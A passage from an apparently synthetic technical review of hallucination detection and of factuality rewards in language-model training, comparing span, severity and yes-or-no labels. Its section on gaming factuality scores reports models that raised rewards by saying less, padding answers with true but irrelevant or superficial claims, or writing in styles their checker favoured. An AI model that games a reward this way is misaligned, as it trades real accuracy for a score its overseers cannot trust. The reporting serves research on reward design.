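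They do have a good argument for the rule. In one RAGTruth summary, annotators marked a whole 118-character sentence that named the traffic app Waze as the leading cause of felonious police deaths. The source had said ambush attacks, so only the word "Waze" was wrong. A detector that marked just that word would have an IoU of 0.03. Enoki also led on a test whose units are fixed in advance, so that boundaries don't affect the score. Its AUROC there was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for a prompted GPT-5.2, a much smaller lead than on Mu-SHROOM.

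### What the detectors miss

Boundary disputes explain many of the apparent failures in SHAM-Bench. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 true spans (74.9%) at least partly. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that it missed completely:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Labelling error: the human mark is questionable | 64% |
| The text overgeneralises from the source | 14% |
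| The text adds an unsupported detail | 11% |
| The text attributes something to the wrong source or person | 7% |
| The text adds subjective language | 3% |

If the 64% is right, about 1,600 of the true spans are doubtful, and GPT-5-mini found 89% of the rest. The 89% is probably too high. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and it comes from the same company as the detector, so both models may treat the same unsupported statements as supported. The "labelling error" category also includes modest inferences from the source, which a stricter reader would call hallucinations. Any overlap also counts as a find, however long the mark, and when GPT-5-mini's marks were too long, the average excess was 23 words.

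Finding the exact error is harder than noticing that there is one. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in encyclopedia passages and factual answers and tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at judging whether a text contained an error, with about 84% accuracy. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, where answering "uncertain" every time would earn 50%. Almost all the models did substantially worse at locating the false words and correcting them.

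None of these scores account for severity, even when the original data includes it. SHAM-Bench reduces FaithBench's three labels to hallucinated or not hallucinated, so its scores can't show whether a detector missed harmless additions or clear inventions.

### Recall by severity

Suppose a set of summaries contains 20 minor errors, such as wrong admission dates, and 5 major ones, such as denied allergies. Detector P finds 18 minor errors and 1 major one. Detector Q finds 10 minor errors and all 5 major ones.

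The simplest way to compare them is to calculate recall separately at each level of severity. P finds 90% of the minor errors and 20% of the major ones, while Q finds 50% and 100%. To get a single number, researchers can weight each error. If $n_s$ is the number of errors with severity $s$, $f_s$ the number that the detector finds and $w_s$ the weight, then

$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_s w_s f_s}{\sum_s w_s n_s}$$

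| | Minor errors found | Major errors found | Plain recall | Weighted recall (major = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 18 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 23/45 = 0.51 |
| Detector Q | 10 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 35/45 = 0.78 |

P has higher plain recall, but Q has higher weighted recall. The two detectors tie when a major error counts as 2 minor ones, so Q is the better choice for anyone who thinks a denied allergy is more than twice as bad as a wrong date. The weight of 5 comes from translation research, but any weight above 2 would rank Q first.

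With only five major errors, chance could explain much of the difference between P and Q. The 95% confidence intervals for their recall on major errors overlap, running from about 1% to 72% for P and from 48% to 100% for Q.

Evaluations that report recall by severity also need to report a false-alarm rate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six AI judges on records of AI agents that retrieve laboratory results and order drugs in a simulated hospital system. When the judges could see the agents' actions but not the system's replies, they missed none of the most harmful errors but flagged 39% of the correct records. When they also saw the replies and the agents' reasoning, they missed 6% of the most harmful errors and flagged 6% of the correct records, which is far more useful.

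False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of records contained an error, compared with 63% if 5% did.

False alarms are harder to grade than misses because there is no real error whose severity could set the weight. One solution is to have the detector assign a severity to each error it marks. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation-error detectors, takes the marks that a detector labels severe and calculates what share match a severe error in the answer key. A detector can't improve this share by labeling everything severe, but it can by labeling only its most confident marks severe, so a benchmark must also report recall on severe errors.

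Unlike weighted recall, the "severity-weighted" F1 in the 2025 WMT translation competition gives a marked character full credit if the detector assigns the right severity and half credit if it assigns the wrong one (*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, 2026). This tests whether a detector can grade errors. But the metric penalizes missing a major error no more than missing a minor error of the same length, and it penalizes calling a major error minor as much as the reverse. In the summary with the sister and the allergy, the detector that finds only the sister would still score higher, 0.74 to 0.59.

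### When the detector gives a number

Most detectors produce a score, and graded labels allow a stricter test of it than AUROC. AUROC measures only whether hallucinated outputs score higher than clean ones, so the order of the hallucinated outputs among themselves has no effect. Rank correlation includes that order. Kendall's $\tau$, a common version, looks at every pair of outputs:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

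Suppose experts grade the possible harm of summaries A, B and C as 1, 3 and 2, and a detector gives them scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. It puts A below B and A below C correctly but C above B wrongly, so $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. (Graded labels produce many ties, and other versions of the formula correct for them.)

A detector with a low correlation may still detect errors well. Many detectors estimate the probability that an output contains an error, and a good one should give A a probability close to 1 because its date is wrong. Ranking outputs by harm also requires estimating how bad each error would be.

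A rejection curve is closer to how a hospital would use the scores. Staff can't recheck every summary, so they start with the ones the detector rates most suspicious. The curve shows the average quality of the remaining summaries as staff remove more of the suspicious ones. Yes-or-no labels can only measure that quality as the share of clean summaries, while graded labels can also measure it as average harm.

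A benchmark might contain six clean summaries, three with a minor error (1 point each) and one with a major error (5 points). Detector S ranks the major error first, followed by the three minor ones. Detector T ranks the minor errors first and the major one fourth. Both rank all the clean summaries last.

| Summaries removed | Average harm left, S | Average harm left, T | Share of remaining summaries with an error (both) |
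|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With yes-or-no labels, S and T have the same curve and a perfect AUROC of 1. With graded labels, S is clearly better if staff can check only one, two or three summaries. To turn the curve into a single number, researchers compare the detector's improvement over random removal with the improvement from a perfect order. Over the four steps, S gets 1 and T gets 0.39. If staff can always check four, the two detectors are equally good, so the relevant part of the curve depends on how many summaries the hospital's staff can check.

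### Are worse errors easier to detect?

The evidence suggests that detectors find worse errors more easily, for some meanings of "worse". If this were always true, plain recall would understate the detectors' value, and grading severity would matter less.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations and don't consult any outside facts. They fed Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect answers to three kinds of question and made the errors larger in three steps. The table shows AUROC for the measure that did best on the largest errors:

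| Question | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two numbers | 0.88 (off by 1 to 9) | 0.91 (10 to 99) | 0.92 (100 to 999) |
| Year of a famous event | 0.61 (off by 1 to 5) | 0.70 (6 to 20) | 0.75 (21 to 50) |
| How often a word appears | 0.58 (off by 1) | 0.60 (off by 2) | 0.65 (off by 3) |

Larger errors were easier to detect in all three, though the gains were sometimes small. The absolute scores are probably too high, because each is from the best of the model's 32 layers. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of question, even the best measure reached only 0.60 on large errors. Comparing each answer with slightly altered versions of itself raised AUROC on small errors to as much as 0.96.

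"Severity" in this study means the size of a numerical error, which is a poor guide to harm. Mr Lee's admission date is off by only one day, but that matters a great deal in the lawsuit about his delayed treatment. The denial of his allergy has no numerical size. The study's closest case to that denial is the insertion of "not" before a correct answer, which the researchers treat as a loss of confidence. For historical years, the best measure detected these insertions with an AUROC of 0.80. However, the ordinary correct answers had no extra word in that position, so the measure may have detected the added word rather than the falsehood.

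Translation research offers a more realistic test. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists mark errors in 600 translations from English to Russian and grade them from 1 to 5. They then measured how many of the marked errors other people and AI systems found, and how many of those graded 4 or 5:

| | Recall, all errors | Recall, severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT-MC (three AI models combined) | 60.3% | 82.0% |
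| ORBIT-SC (one AI model) | 51.5% | 74.7% |
| Another expert linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM (AI) | 24.6% | 45.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL (AI) | 18.3% | 33.5% |
| Annotators from the WMT competition | 12.3% | 26.6% |

Every detector found severe errors more often than less severe ones. The detectors rank in the same order in both columns, so plain recall would have picked the same winner here, unlike in the example of P and Q. The researchers used these translations to help design the two ORBIT systems, which may favour those systems. Some of the gap between the columns also reflects doubt about the labels, because the lowest grade covers "negligible or arguable" errors, and a second expert will often leave an arguable error unmarked.

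Severity and visibility may overlap in translation, since an error that wrecks a sentence is hard to overlook. But a dangerous error can also read well, as some of RAGTruth's "subtle" errors do. One of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested had a recall of 71%, but only 42% for responses whose marked spans were all subtle. Qiu and colleagues also grade their planted errors as obvious, moderate or subtle. These labels reflect how hard an error is to spot, so a low score on subtle errors doesn't measure how much harm the detector would let through.

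The phrase "no known allergies" in summary B would look normal to any detector that searches for unusual text, because real medical notes often use it. A detector that compares the summary with the note has a better chance of catching the error, provided that it connects the general denial with one drug in the note. Summary C should be the easiest for both kinds of detector to catch.

Few studies grade clinical harm, and their results are mixed. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in correct records and graded the harm each could do, using fixed rules that no clinician reviewed. The judges were better at telling faulty records from correct ones when the error was in the most harmful grade, where the difference between their flag rates for the two was 16 percentage points larger than for the other grades. But that grade contained only 12 errors, and nine of them were wrong doses, which the judges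 generally found easy to detect. The larger difference may therefore be due more to the type of error than to its harm.

Even for dosing errors, detection varied between judges. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size missed none. The judges had most trouble with values that an agent misreported from the patient's record, the kind of error closest to a hallucinated summary. Most of the judges missed 18 errors in the two most harmful grades, all of this kind. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. The judges had found these nine errors but treated them as unimportant, and a plain recall score would count them as undetected.

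A grader can also fail to penalize a very large error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in answers to medical questions and had an AI grader score them with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One answer gave a dose that was wrong by a factor of 100, and its score was indistinguishable from that of the safe answer. A grader that follows a rubric checks the facts that the rubric's author thought of, so it can miss a dangerous statement that no criterion covers. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

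In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, the scores distinguished the two mainly through criteria about specific facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, the chance that the correct answer outscored a hard-to-detect hallucination (counting ties as half) fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Better evidence about harm would require many more major errors. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a test needs roughly 140 of them. Asgari and colleagues found 19 major hallucinations per 100 clinical notes, and at that rate researchers would have to check more than 700 notes by hand. Planting errors takes much less work, and researchers can plant as many of a given kind, such as denied allergies, as they need. But Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector may learn or exploit the habits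 of whoever planted the errors, and its score may not carry over to the mistakes that models make by themselves.

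## Does training on finer labels reduce hallucinations more than training on yes-or-no labels?

Training on finer labels doesn't always produce a better model. In some experiments, models improved more when every sentence had its own reward, but in the most direct comparison so far, a yes-or-no reward reduced hallucinations more than a reward for the share of correct claims. The experiments are hard to compare because a finer label can record which words are wrong, how much of the answer is wrong, or how bad the errors are, and each kind of information affects training differently.

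### From a label to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and receives a reward for each. Training then makes the wording of high-reward answers more likely and that of low-reward answers less likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

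Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update for every word in the answer.

Suppose a model summarises Mr Lee's note four times. Two summaries are clean and earn 1, while the other two are identical to summary B and earn 0. The clean ones have an advantage of +1 and the copies of B have −1. That −1 applies to all 14 words of B, including "3 March" and "pneumonia", which are correct. Labels for sentences or spans can aim the penalty better:

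| Words in summary B | One reward for the answer | One reward per sentence | Penalty for the marked span |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Lee entered hospital on 3 March with pneumonia." | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| "He has" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "no known allergies" | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Training with a single reward can eventually solve it, because "3 March" also appears in the clean summaries, where it gets +1, so the updates for the date roughly cancel out, while "no known allergies" appears only in penalised summaries. But this takes many varied samples, especially if the answers are long.

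When training penalizes a long answer for an error, most of the penalty falls on correct words. *DEEPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images and video, examined 600 failed answers from two benchmarks. Errors made up only 6.4% of the tokens on one benchmark and 7.1% on the other. Its training method nearly doubles the update for each error token, but about 88% of the total update still fell on other tokens.

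Scoring by the number of errors has the same problem. If B scores 0.75 because three of its four claims are correct, all 14 words still get that score, including those in the incorrect claim.

### Rewards for sentences and spans

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case for finer rewards in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions from passages of text. Annotators marked irrelevant text, unsupported facts and missing information in its answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict each kind of error. The reward model for facts gave each sentence +1 if it predicted no error and −1 if it did, so the reward was finer in location but still yes-or-no for each sentence.

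The researchers compared the finer rewards with a single reward per answer, based on which of two answers people preferred overall. The reward model for facts flagged errors in 25.1% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 21.9% after training on preferences and 18.4% after training on the finer rewards. Human annotators also found fewer factual errors with the finer rewards. In overall quality, they preferred the model trained on finer rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. With 200 examples, that difference could be due to chance.

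The single reward also came from a weak model, which predicted people's preferences correctly only 57.2% of the time. The finer rewards may therefore have worked better because they were more accurate, not because they applied to sentences. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on toxic language, using the same program to score either the whole text or each new sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with one per sentence. This is good evidence that marking where a problem occurs helps, although the test didn't involve hallucinations.

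Evidence from translation is more mixed. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) compares rewards for whole sentences with rewards for individual tokens. In one comparison where both used the same scoring model, token rewards led to better results on four of six quality measures and worse results on two.

Another approach is to reward corrections, because a penalty makes "no known allergies" less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. *Features as Rewards* (2026) finds names, dates and other entities that may be wrong in text by Google's Gemma-3-12B, has the model act on each one and rewards that action. In summary B, the model could withdraw the statement about allergies or replace it with the penicillin allergy, and the reward would apply only to that change.

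### Training detectors

Span labels are also useful for training detectors to highlight hallucinated words. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth to reason about an output and then list its hallucinated spans. The reward was the character F1 between the detector's marks and the human ones. The smaller detector reached an average F1 of 55.9 out of 100, compared with 50.1 for a version that learned to reproduce the human marks without reasoning. Both versions used the same span labels, so the gain reflects the training method, not finer labels.

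The span reward also encouraged the detector to mark too few errors. As in SHAM-Bench, a detector gets the full score on a clean output by marking nothing, but on a hallucinated output it must mark exactly the right spans. Marking nothing is therefore often the safest choice, and the detector's recall fell during training with ordinary GRPO.

Lowering the reward for clean outputs doesn't help, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Halving rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 leaves the advantages at 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for clean outputs after the rescaling. Recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, and precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. *SOPO* (2026) keeps the span reward but averages it over several attempts at the same output, to encourage the detector to correct itself early.

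Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it writes. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity in the training answers as supported or not. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A method that measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers reached 0.71, but it had no labels to learn from. The paper comes closest to testing finer labels when it compares two sets of probes for a smaller Llama model. Probes trained on trivia answers, with one labelled entity each, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on the same number of long answers. But each long answer contained many labelled entities, so the probes trained on long answers had more labels as well as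 finer ones.

Those labels were noisy. When the researchers planted errors in encyclopedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The marks were also often too wide. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. The training therefore combined two losses:

$$L=(1-\omega)\,L_{\text{tokens}}+\omega\,L_{\text{spans}}$$

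The first loss compares the probe's score for every token with the label. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each marked entity. The weight $\omega$ rose from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end the probe was learning from one yes-or-no label per entity.

Better detection doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" when their probes flagged a token as a possible hallucination. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

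Detectors trained on coarser labels can also perform better on unfamiliar data. In Huang and Lane's results, MiniCheck, which was trained on yes-or-no labels, has an average sentence F1 of 0.71 on the four SHAM-Bench tasks that don't come entirely from RAGTruth. The two detectors trained on RAGTruth's marked spans average 0.57 (LettuceDetect) and 0.55 (RAGTruth's own detector). The three differ in size and training data, so the type of label may not explain the gap. MiniCheck also can't show which words in a sentence are wrong.

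### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for a yes-or-no reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each answer, a program retrieved passages from relevant web pages, and a larger model checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Admitting ignorance also earned 1. A separate penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

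The researchers compared this with a reward based on VeriScore, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports:

| Measure | Before training | Share of correct claims as reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers, 8B model | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong claims in long answers, 4B model | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Wrong short answers, 8B model | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
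| Wrong short answers, 4B model | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
| General answer quality (AlpacaEval), 8B model | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| General answer quality (AlpacaEval), 4B model | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

The yes-or-no reward did better on every row, without the model dropping much correct information. In biographies by the larger model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

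Some of the advantages are smaller than they look. On one of the two test sets of long answers, the larger model's error rate was 29.2% with the yes-or-no reward and 29.5% when the reward was the share of correct claims. The improvement on short answers came mostly from abstaining. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the larger model declined to answer 55.2% of the time after training. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, but judging from the published figures, its correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. That gain depends on the reward for abstaining, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, and not on how finely the label grades an error.

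The researchers' main explanation is that a model can earn partial credit without fixing its errors. Suppose an answer has $F$ correct claims out of $T$, and the model adds one more claim that has a probability $q$ of being correct. The expected share of correct claims rises whenever

$$q>\frac{F}{T}$$

Summary B first scores 3 out of 4. Adding "Pneumonia affects the lungs" raises its score to 4 out of 5, even though the summary still denies the allergy. With the yes-or-no reward, B gets no reward with or without the added sentence. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore did tend to write superficial, general statements.

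The yes-or-no reward has the opposite weakness of favouring short answers. In one test with a weak penalty for drifting, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

The closest test of yes-or-no against graded rewards used the same checker for both. When the checker rated each answer's factuality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the model learned to raise its score by writing in styles the checker rated more highly. But limiting the reward to two values isn't enough. When the researchers gave full reward to every answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, the quality of general answers still suffered. Under that rule, summaries A and B would both earn 1, because three quarters of the claims in each are correct.

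### How models game a factuality score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, kept a graded reward but added terms to make it harder to game. They warn that a model can raise its share of correct claims by saying less, since an answer with a single correct claim scores as well as one with 50. It can also do so by giving correct information that doesn't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

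Their reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if an AI judge prefers the answer to one by the original model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. The last column shows how often another AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's:

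| Reward | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
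| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded only for accuracy gave more correct claims than before, but they were less relevant. The "+1" in the first term may have discouraged short answers, because one correct claim out of one scores only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. Rewarding detail as well improved the answers' scores on both factual measures, but the judge rated them worse. Adding the comparison with the original model's answer solved most of the problem, and the researchers' main version leaves out the detail term.

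*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* discourages true but uninformative statements by rating each statement for informativeness as well as truth, then converting the ratings into rewards for individual tokens. A general remark about pneumonia would then receive a lower reward than the fact that Mr Lee is allergic to penicillin.

### Can both results be right?

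The results of Wu and colleagues don't conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Wu and colleagues moved the reward from the whole answer to its parts. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two rewards for the whole answer, neither of which could assign credit to particular words. A yes-or-no reward for each sentence might work better than either, but their study didn't test one.

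The graded reward that did worse than the yes-or-no reward was also easy to game because, as described, it didn't check whether answers were relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used such a check, which raised the judge's preference for the trained model from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. A fairer comparison would test the yes-or-no reward against a graded reward with that check.

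Labelling errors could favour either finer or yes-or-no labels. Claim labels depend on a program that splits up the answer and finds evidence for each piece, and both steps can fail. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector with a yes-or-no reward because the small model that writes its practice examples can't reliably mark the errors it plants. But under an all-or-nothing rule, a single false alarm removes the whole reward. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, independently of one another, a fully correct answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of earning no reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the answer as a whole and penalising only contradictions, not missing support.

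All-or-nothing rewards should work best when the task is easy enough that the model can already produce some error-free answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and writes 30 per answer. If the errors are independent, only about 4% of its answers are error-free, and 71% of groups of eight contain no error-free answer. All the answers in such a group get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A graded reward would still score an answer with one error above an answer with six. Partly for this reason, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines the two kinds of reward, adding the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the final answer.

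The main comparison also varied more than the type of label. The yes-or-no checker saw eight passages of up to 512 tokens for the whole answer, while VeriScore used four passages of up to 256 tokens for each claim. The yes-or-no method also processed answers two to four times as fast. The researchers set a rule to stop training once any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the larger model trained on VeriScore had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. A version from earlier in training might have kept more of its quality, perhaps with a smaller gain in accuracy.

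### Training on severity

Nearly all of these rewards measure the extent of errors, not their severity, so a model gets as much reward for correcting Mr Lee's admission date as for correcting his listed allergy. If dates are easier to correct, training may improve those first.

Very little research tests whether grading severity helps. The translation study does use severity, but both versions in the comparison above took their rewards from graded error spans, so it mainly tests location. A more direct test comes from Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe images without inventing things. They used direct preference optimisation and graded the errors in the rejected answer of each pair as minor (1), moderate (2) or major (3). Lower scores are better:

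| Training | Object HalBench, per response | AMBER, hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 |
| Standard, no severity | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| Same pairs, weighted by severity | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| Severity margin, pairs checked by AI | 36.0 | 25.5 |
| The same, with two worked examples for the AI checkers | 40.3 | 26.9 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same pairs, and their results are almost identical. The training data also differs in the last two rows, so their differences could come from the checking. Alqahtani and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

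This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter, because the study averages the grades within each answer. An answer with one major error scores 3, but adding a minor error lowers its score to 2, so the worse answer counts as less severe.

The severity margin was also tiny. The loss for each pair was

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-\lambda\bar S)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training, and $\bar S$ is the average severity divided by 3. With the study's settings ($\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$), a rejected answer with only major errors initially produces an update less than 2% stronger than one with only minor errors, and the gap can never exceed 3.4%.

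Chaduvula and colleagues use the same kind of margin with a yes-or-no label and set $\lambda$ to 100. Their method also swaps any pair in which people preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, though Gemma-2-2B's rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Yes-or-no labels can therefore be enough for a large improvement, but the study didn't test finer ones. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have partly learned its preferences.

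Another recent approach weights errors by how hard they are to notice. In one method tested in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a correct answer earns $+u$ and an incorrect one $-u$, where

$$u=1+\lambda(1-a)$$

and $a$ is people's accuracy on that question. This covers one part of expected harm, the chance that nobody catches the error, but not the damage that follows. A trivial detail that people struggle to check would get more weight than a dangerous dose that they usually catch.

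A better test would train the same model on the same answers with three sets of labels (yes-or-no, number of wrong claims, and severity) and count the dangerous errors each version still makes. The severity grades would have to be more reliable than the ones AI judges have produced so far. If a judge exaggerates the severity of errors in wordy answers, as ERRORQUAKE's judges did, a model could lower its severity score by writing less and still wrongly tell the doctor that Mr Lee has no allergies.
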